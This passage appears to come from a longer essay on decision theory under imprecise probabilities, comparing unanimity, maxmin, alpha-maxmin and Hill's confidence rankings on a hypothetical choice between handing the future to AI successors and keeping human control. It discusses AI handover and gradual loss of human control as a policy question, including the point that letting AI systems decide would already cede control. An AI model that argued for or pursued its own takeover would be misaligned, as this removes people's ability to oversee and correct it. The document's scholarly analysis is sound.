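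| Option | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.95 | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | 75 | 90 | 5 | 47.5 |
| Human control | 20 | 80 | 40 | 50 |

Human control now ranks higher, although the difference between the options is the same as before on every prior. The unanimity rule and the first measure cannot make this mistake, because they depend only on those differences. Supporters of grading reply that people care about the total outcome, so the background may legitimately matter. This reply is hard to accept when the background is a civilisation nobody can influence.

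Vague boundaries also remain a problem. If the lower edge of the set could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3 and the upper edge anywhere from 0.95 to 1, the midpoint could be from 0.5 to 0.65. The break-even probability of 0.6 is inside that range, so people still couldn't say which option was better.

### Hill's two ways to complete the choice

In a 2016 model, Hill combines the unanimity rule with a confidence ranking. One option is better than another if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set that the cautiousness function assigns to the choice. This model assigns stakes to the choice between the two options rather than to each option separately, so it evaluates both on the same set of priors.

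In the low-confidence and medium illustrative sets, handover is better on every prior. In the widest set, the one used so far, the options are unranked. The fringe prior therefore matters only when the choice requires high confidence, and even then it leads only to indecision. This improves on the plain unanimity rule, under which the prior would have the same effect on every choice, however small. The survey-based figures are less favourable, because their medium set already extends to 0.70.

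A government that has to act can't remain undecided. Hill distinguishes two ways to reach a decision. One is to rely only on the beliefs people hold with enough confidence for the decision, and apply a rule that always gives an answer. The other is to use all their beliefs, including those they hold with little confidence. In a centred ranking, this means using the single prior in the middle.

| How people complete the choice | Priors used | Handover | Human control | Choice |
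|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only beliefs held with enough confidence, using maxmin | 0.05 to 0.95 | 5 | 40 | human control |
| The same beliefs, using alpha-maxmin with α at 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 50 | 40 | handover |
| All beliefs | 0.2 | 80 | 40 | handover |

If people use only their confident beliefs and apply maxmin, the extreme prior can again block an option by itself. Alpha-maxmin avoids this but needs a value for α. *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) alpha-MEU* studies a combination in which people follow the unanimity rule where it gives an answer, and use alpha-maxmin on the same priors where it doesn't but they still have to choose.

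If people use all their beliefs, the extreme prior has no influence, but an irreversible decision then depends on the estimate they trust least. Narrowing the set gradually and stopping at the widest one that gives a unanimous verdict leads to the same choice, because every set in a centred ranking contains the central prior, so a unanimous verdict always agrees with it. An agnostic whose smallest set runs from 0.1 to 0.9 has no central prior to use. Hill suggests that such a person could apply maxmin to the smallest set. She would then keep human control, because its lowest expected value across the set is 40, compared with 10 for the alternative.

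When the unanimity rule doesn't settle a choice, many people would do nothing. The economist Truman Bewley, whose work introduced the rule to economics, proposed that people keep to the status quo unless a change is better under every prior. If the status quo is human control, a single pessimistic prior can again block handover. But if control is already passing to AI systems through many small decisions, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the status quo is a gradual handover. Stopping it would then have to be better under every prior, so a single optimistic prior could keep the handover going.

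### Keeping one estimate and asking how fragile it is

Lewis would replace the set with a single precise probability and a judgement about how easily further thought or evidence could change it. A *resilient* estimate would stay much the same after years of study, while a *fragile* one might change a lot. In his view, the troubling cases of cluelessness are those where the estimate is fragile, a lot depends on it, and people have a reasonable prospect of improving it.

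Lewis's evidence that precise guesses are worth making comes from forecasting tournaments. In December 2017, one tournament included the question of whether another member state would schedule a referendum on leaving the European Union or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of the 27 countries and guessed 10%. No country scheduled one, and his error score was 0.02, where 0 is perfect and a guess of 50% always scores 0.5. Across many such questions, his average was about 0.23, and the median forecaster's was about 0.32. Somebody with a set of priors from 0.02 to 0.6 could not have said whether to take an even bet against a referendum, and would have missed an easy gain.

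Lewis expects the objection that long-run questions have no track record. He replies that forecasters also have to extrapolate, for instance when they decide how much a rumour about a White House official should change the odds of his dismissal. His reply makes it plausible that careful guesses about the long run are better than nothing, but it gives weaker support to guesses about machine consciousness, which nobody can check against the outcome.

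If *p* is 0.2, handover is worth 80. If research could settle whether the successors' future would be valuable, people would hand over if it would be and keep control if it wouldn't, which is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40, or 88. Waiting for that research is therefore worthwhile if the delay reduces the value by less than 8 points. But if the estimate is resilient, and no research could move it outside the range from 0.1 to 0.4, handover would be the better choice whatever people found, so they would gain nothing by waiting.

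Fragility therefore affects whether people should wait, but not what they should do if they can't. Someone with a fragile estimate of 0.2 and no time left should hand over the future just as readily as someone with a resilient estimate of 0.2. Hill objects to this with the example of a doctor who thinks each of two patients has a two-thirds chance of having a disease. The tests all agree for one patient and conflict for the other. The treatment is invasive, so it seems reasonable to be more cautious with the second patient, but a single probability leads to the same treatment for both. Hill grants that Bayesians can describe the difference as one of resilience, but says it still plays no part in their choice.

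### Waiting as a third option

People who keep their set of priors can also put off the decision. Suppose again that research would settle the matter, and that waiting for it costs *c* points. Waiting is then worth

100(1 − *p*) + 40*p* − *c* = 100 − 60*p* − *c*.

| Cost of waiting | Waiting when *p* = 0.05 (handover is worth 95) | Waiting when *p* = 0.95 (human control is worth 40) | What the unanimity rule permits |
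|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 42 | only waiting |
| 2.5 | 94.5 | 40.5 | waiting or handover |
| 5 | 92 | 38 | all three |

If little is lost by waiting, it is better than both other options under every prior, so the indecision disappears. Even the sceptic with *p* at 0.95 agrees, because she thinks there is a 5% chance that research will show she is wrong and reveal a future worth 100. The optimist agrees because research might prevent a disaster.

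This agreement depends on the research working. Suppose the research had only a one in ten chance of settling the matter, and people kept control if it failed. On the sceptic's prior, waiting would then beat human control only if the delay lost less than 0.3 points. On the optimist's prior, waiting would not beat handover even if the delay lost nothing. Given how little we can learn about consciousness from the available evidence, one in ten may be too high.

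In Hill's model of deferral, people may pay to wait even if they expect to learn nothing. They decide at once if all the priors in the relevant set agree. If the priors disagree, people compare the cost of deferring with the psychological cost of deciding without enough confidence, which is higher for decisions that require more confidence. If deferring costs at least as much, they decide using their central prior.

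Suppose the psychological burden of deciding about handover is 15 points. If waiting loses 10 points, people wait. If competition between countries raises that loss to 20, they act on their central estimate of 0.2 and hand over the future permanently. Time pressure would therefore move them from the most cautious response to the boldest one, with no change in the evidence. A society could avoid this by deciding in advance to use maxmin on the widest set if it ran out of time. It would then keep human control, and the extreme prior would again determine the decision.

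Hill also considers people who expect to learn something by deferring. He adds the value of the information to the psychological cost, so if conclusive research is worth 8 points, they would accept a delay that loses them up to 23. He warns that the amount people will give up to defer can therefore overstate how much they expect to learn. His example is investors who pay fund managers more than the managers' information is worth, perhaps to avoid making a hard decision themselves. A government might likewise describe a delay of several years before handover as research when it delayed mainly because the choice was uncomfortable.

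Deferring can also mean leaving the decision to someone better informed. When the decision is whether to hand control to AI systems, the best-informed party might be the systems themselves, and letting them decide would already give them much of that control.

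## Does ranking remove the choice of what to admit, or move it?

None of these rules tells people which priors to use. Before anyone can apply maxmin, alpha-maxmin or the unanimity rule, someone has to decide whether a prior with *p* at 0.95 belongs in the set. Hill's confidence ranking makes that decision less drastic, because people can admit the prior without letting it affect every choice. But a critic can reply that they now have to make four choices instead of one:

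1. the order of the priors, from best to worst supported
2. the outer limit, beyond which people ignore a prior altogether
3. the boundaries between levels of confidence
4. the level of confidence that given stakes require.

Any of the four can change the verdict on handover. The boundaries, for example, can change it even when the priors, their order and the outer limit stay the same. Suppose the nested sets widen gradually, with upper edges running from 0.2 to 0.95, and people use the narrowest set in each level. If the high level starts with the set that ends at 0.55, handover scores 45 and beats human control, which scores 40. If it starts with the set that ends at 0.65, handover scores 35 and loses.

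*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* concedes much of this, calling the construction of the nested sets the "major research question" facing the approach and saying that grouping them into levels is partly a matter of convention. The hurricane insurer had a scientific reason for moving a boundary, since one of its models was built for another region, but it is hard to think of a similar reason for choosing between 0.55 and 0.65.

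Excluding a prior by setting an outer limit also amounts to placing it at a level that no decision requires. The same paper points out that the full interval from 0 to 1 always has the highest level of confidence, because a probability can't lie outside it. People avoid using that interval only because a narrower one usually has the highest level too. If none did, handover would score 0. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, likewise gives every ranking a final level, labelled infinity, that contains all possible priors.

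### One case out of six

An example shows how much the ranking affects the verdict. Suppose the middle set runs from 0.1 to 0.4 and the outer set from 0.05 to 0.5, leaving aside the extreme prior of 0.95. People can put the extreme prior in the middle set (and so also in the outer set), in the outer set only, or in neither. The decision about handover can require either the middle set or the outer set. The table shows the choice in each case, with handover's score in brackets.

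| Where people put the prior at 0.95 | Handover requires the middle set | Handover requires the outer set | Plain maxmin over all admitted priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle set | human control (5) | human control (5) | human control (5) |
| Outer set only | handover (60) | human control (5) | human control (5) |
| Nowhere | handover (60) | handover (50) | handover (50) |

Ranking and plain maxmin lead to different choices in only one of the six cases, where the prior is only in the outer set and handover requires the middle set. In the other five, people could have made the same choice without ranking, by deciding whether to admit the prior.

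People reach that one case only if they accept both that 0.95 is too poorly supported for the middle set and that handover doesn't need the outer set. The second claim is hard to defend for an irreversible choice with about the highest stakes possible. The old dispute about which priors to admit continues as a dispute about confidence levels, because supporters of handover who fail to get the prior excluded can still argue for a lower level, and opponents who fail to get it into the middle set can still argue for a higher one.

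But the table covers only one decision. A far-fetched prior usually belongs only in the outer set, and most decisions have moderate stakes, so ranking probably matters in the most common case. That case includes reversible trials of AI control, which plain maxmin would reject because of one fringe prior. The critic's argument is therefore strong for full handover but much weaker for the smaller decisions that would come before it.

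### Who should make each choice?

Splitting one choice into four could be progress even for handover if the right people make each choice, with experts supplying the ranking and policy makers deciding how cautious to be. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, gives a further reason for this division. An expert who reports a single interval must choose between a wide one that is probably right and a narrow one that is more useful. The best compromise depends on what people will use the interval for, so it is partly a value judgement. With a ranking, she can report that *p* is between 0.1 and 0.4 with medium confidence and between 0.05 and 0.95 with high confidence, and leave others to decide which range to use.

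Voters could also hold decision-makers to account more easily if a committee had to publish a ranking and the government had to state how much confidence it required. They could then see whether a refusal of handover reflected new evidence or more caution. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* suggests that public and political debate could settle how cautious a policy should be, much as a company might set rules for when it may sell insurance.

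The boundaries between levels don't fit neatly into this division, because calling a range "high confidence" is partly a judgement about evidence and partly a decision about how to use the words. The hurricane insurer sensibly consulted the modellers before drawing its boundaries, but this meant that the people who chose how cautious to be also helped decide what the levels contained.

### When the experts disagree

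Experts may also disagree about the order of the priors. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applied Hill's approach to a new earthquake hazard model for Italy, which combines 11 models of earthquake frequency. The 11 models' estimates for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 range from about 3 to 17 a year. The official method weights each model by its predictive performance and its scores from an expert panel, giving an average of about 5.7 a year.

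The two models that the panel rated highest give 4.75 and 6.1. Zanetti treats the panel as equally confident in both and builds a ranking with two centres. He argues that the average hides this split, because the panel might well reject a figure like 5.4, about halfway between the two. His ranking leaves a gap there. Hill's 2013 model would have filled the gap, but Hill's later work allows sets with gaps. The ranking doesn't show whether each expert is undecided between the two models or half the panel supports each one.

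The order of the models also changes the result in Zanetti's figures. If the models are ranked by predictive performance alone, the top two give about 6.2 and 7 earthquakes a year. An engineer who planned for the worst estimate in the smallest set would use 7 with this ranking and 6.1 with the panel's, even with the same models and data. Researchers on machine consciousness would have to settle such a dispute without a track record.

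One response is to ask experts for less agreement. Zanetti describes American guidance from 1997 on assessing earthquake hazards, under which experts only have to accept that the final probability distribution represents the panel or the wider scientific community, and need not believe it themselves. Consciousness researchers might likewise agree that a ranking represents their field fairly even if each would have ordered the priors differently.

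Someone would still have to merge their opinions. In Hill's recent work, each expert's ranking assigns a level to every prior, and a formula combines these into a level for the group. Suppose an agnostic includes a prior of 0.95 in her smallest set, while a colleague whose best estimate is 0.2 includes it only in his widest. If the levels are numbered 0 for low, 1 for medium and 2 for high, Hill's three example formulas each give that prior a different group level.

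| Formula | The group's level for the prior at 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Lowest level that any expert gives it | low |
| Average level | medium |
| Highest level that any expert gives it | high |

With the first formula, one expert can bring a fringe prior into the group's smallest set, which is the original problem again. With the last, one expert can keep a respectable prior out of every set but the widest. The average avoids both extremes, but it needs numbers. If "high" counted as 10 instead of 2, the average would be 5, well above medium, and the prior would move to the widest set. An order is supposed to be easy for experts to supply, but it is not enough to calculate the average.

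Hill justifies this kind of merging by the principle that it should respect agreements experts reach when they set aside their less confident beliefs. The principle leaves open which formula to use.

He also warns that experts can agree by accident. In his example, two members of a central bank committee consider whether a rise in interest rates would do only limited harm to the labour market and to real estate. Laura, a labour specialist, puts the probability of limited harm at 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for real estate. Ray, a real estate specialist, puts it at 0.1 for labour and 0.9 for real estate. Both put the probability of limited harm to both sectors at 0.09, so the usual weighted average is also 0.09. But if the committee trusted each of them on their own subject, the probability would be much higher.

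The same could happen with handover. Suppose a consciousness researcher puts the probability that the successors would be unconscious at 0.1, and the probability that conscious successors would have worthless goals at 0.6. An expert on AI goals reverses the two probabilities. Each gets a *p* of 0.64, so both oppose handover. If people trusted each expert only on their own subject, both probabilities would be 0.1, *p* would be 0.19, and handover would score 81. Hill's method can give more weight to people's judgements about subjects they know well, but someone has to decide who counts as an expert on machine consciousness.

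### What does "high confidence" mean?

Experts who agree on the order may still use the labels differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already reports both probabilities and confidence. It has said with medium confidence that 1983 to 2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere in 1,400 years. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, but one group could say "medium confidence" where another would say "high confidence".

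A ranking shows which judgements an expert is surer of but, as *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* notes, not how much confidence any of them deserves. If the evidence about AI successors is poor throughout, even the range experts are surest of may deserve only medium confidence.

Hill proposes a common scale for confidence, modelled on a familiar way of checking that people mean the same thing by a probability. Two people who call an event 25% likely can each compare it with drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 5 red balls and 15 blue ones. To compare confidence, Hill varies the number of draws people have seen instead of the mix of balls. Suppose an urn contains 20 balls, each red or blue, and exactly half of the draws seen so far, with each ball replaced, were red. How confident people should be that the probability of red is at least 0.4 depends on how many draws they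 have seen.

They should be more confident after 100 draws than after two. Hill mentions one possible measure of the weight of this evidence, which starts with equal probabilities for every possible mix and updates them by Bayes' rule. By that measure, the judgement has a probability of about 0.68 after two draws, 0.81 after ten and 0.996 after 100. An expert on AI could say that she is as confident that *p* is below 0.6 as she would be about the urn after ten draws. A colleague who said the same would have the same level of confidence, even if the two described it in different words. Hill's online tool collects judgements in this way.

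The scale works only if people can compare the two kinds of evidence. Draws from an urn are easy to count, but evidence about machine consciousness consists of brain experiments, observations of AI systems and philosophical arguments. Hill accepts that some kinds of evidence may not be comparable and leaves the question open.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* raises the deeper objection that if every prior in a ranking already takes account of all the evidence, then every set rests on the same evidence, and the weight of evidence can't be greater for one set than for another. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, reply that gaining confidence by being less precise is legitimate, and blame the opposition on an overzealous Bayesianism. They seem right, because after the same ten draws, anyone should be surer that the probability of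 red is at least 0.1 than that it is at least 0.4.

They add that their proposal doesn't depend on one procedure for producing confidence judgements, and that the IPCC used a version of the disputed procedure in its Sixth Assessment Report. The IPCC's use of it is good evidence that scientists can build such rankings, but it doesn't show that a different group of scientists would have built the same one. A government would want to know whether they would before relying on a ranking to refuse or approve a handover.

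Even a perfect scale would only remove misunderstandings. Two experts could mean the same thing by "high confidence" and still disagree about whether it extends to 0.5 or 0.95. The scale also would not show whether handover required the confidence justified by ten draws or by ten thousand.

### Working backwards from the verdict

Anyone who knows which verdict they want can choose the levels to fit. A supporter of handover could make a plausible case that high confidence starts with the set that ends at 0.55, and an opponent could make one that it starts with the set that ends at 0.65.

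The natural protection is to fix the cautiousness function before anyone knows the ranking. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* treats caution as a stable attitude that people carry from one decision to the next, so a government's record could help to expose special pleading. The function never assigns a smaller set to a decision with higher stakes, so a government that had required the widest set before approving a nuclear reactor could not use the medium set for handover, where the stakes are higher. But if it had used the medium set for the reactor, it could still use either set for handover.

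A government could also keep the function and change the stakes. Suppose it decided that unconscious successors would preserve some of what humanity valued, and raised the value it assigned to a future with them from 0 to 10. The worst outcome of handover would then be less bad, so a smaller set of priors might be enough. The break-even probability would also rise from 0.6 to about 0.67. The government might be sincere, but the change would be suspicious if it came after the experts had reported.

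Keeping the break-even probability from the experts would help, because they couldn't then place a boundary just above or below it. They would still know that a higher *p* counts against handover, which is a reason to ask them separately about consciousness and goals. Zanetti prefers to ask experts directly about the final quantity, partly because they often can't foresee how their judgements about a model's parts will affect the result. For a politically charged decision, that may be an advantage of asking about the parts, because it makes the result harder for them to steer.

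### What a cut-off leaves out

Every way of discarding priors so far has needed a cut-off, including the alpha-cut rule and Chateauneuf and Faro's weights. In *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, the philosopher Paul Weirich examines an early cut-off, Gärdenfors and Sahlin's threshold of reliability. He distinguishes the risk of a bad outcome from *epistemic risk*, the risk of excluding the correct prior. Gärdenfors and Sahlin let people decide how much epistemic risk to take, since a higher threshold excludes more priors. But they then apply maxmin, which fixes the degree of caution about bad outcomes. Someone who finds maxmin too cautious can compensate only by raising the threshold and excluding more priors.

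Hill's model has the same feature when people combine it with maxmin. A society that uses the medium set for handover accepts some risk that the prior it left out was correct, and experts can't tell it how much risk to accept. This supports separating scientific choices from political ones, but it also means a bolder decision may look like a narrower view of the evidence.

Weirich prefers a rule from the statistician I. J. Good, which permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one prior in the set. Good's rule doesn't require people to be cautious, but they can count an option's riskiness as part of its outcome. If people deducted 15 points from every outcome of handover because it was risky, the break-even probability would fall from 0.6 to 0.45. Handover would be the only permissible option if every prior was below 0.45, and admitting a single prior above that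 would make human control permissible too. People would still have to decide which priors to admit, as well as how much to deduct. Weirich suspends judgement about how people should assess such risks.

A cut-off can even make people less cautious, depending on what they apply it to. *Responses to Community Comments*, part of a dispute over sea-level projections, accepts that planners should consider unlikely processes that scientists understand with at least medium confidence, but objects to including processes too poorly understood for robust projections. This cut-off keeps speculation out of expensive decisions, but it also removes some alarming possibilities because scientists know little about them. A review of how the IPCC's latest reports treat the deep ocean found 219 major gaps in the science and warned that the IPCC's emphasis on more certain findings can similarly hide potentially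 serious risks in less-studied parts of the climate system.

Hill's rule instead applies the cut-off to the reassuring judgement. People may rely on the belief that *p* is below 0.6 only if they hold it with enough confidence, so ignorance about AI successors widens the set. If they applied the sea-level standard to handover, they would ignore the danger of unconscious successors until scientists understood it better, and the same ignorance would narrow the set. A law that required only "at least medium confidence" before a handover could be read either way, so it would have to specify whether people needed that confidence to act on the danger or to dismiss it.
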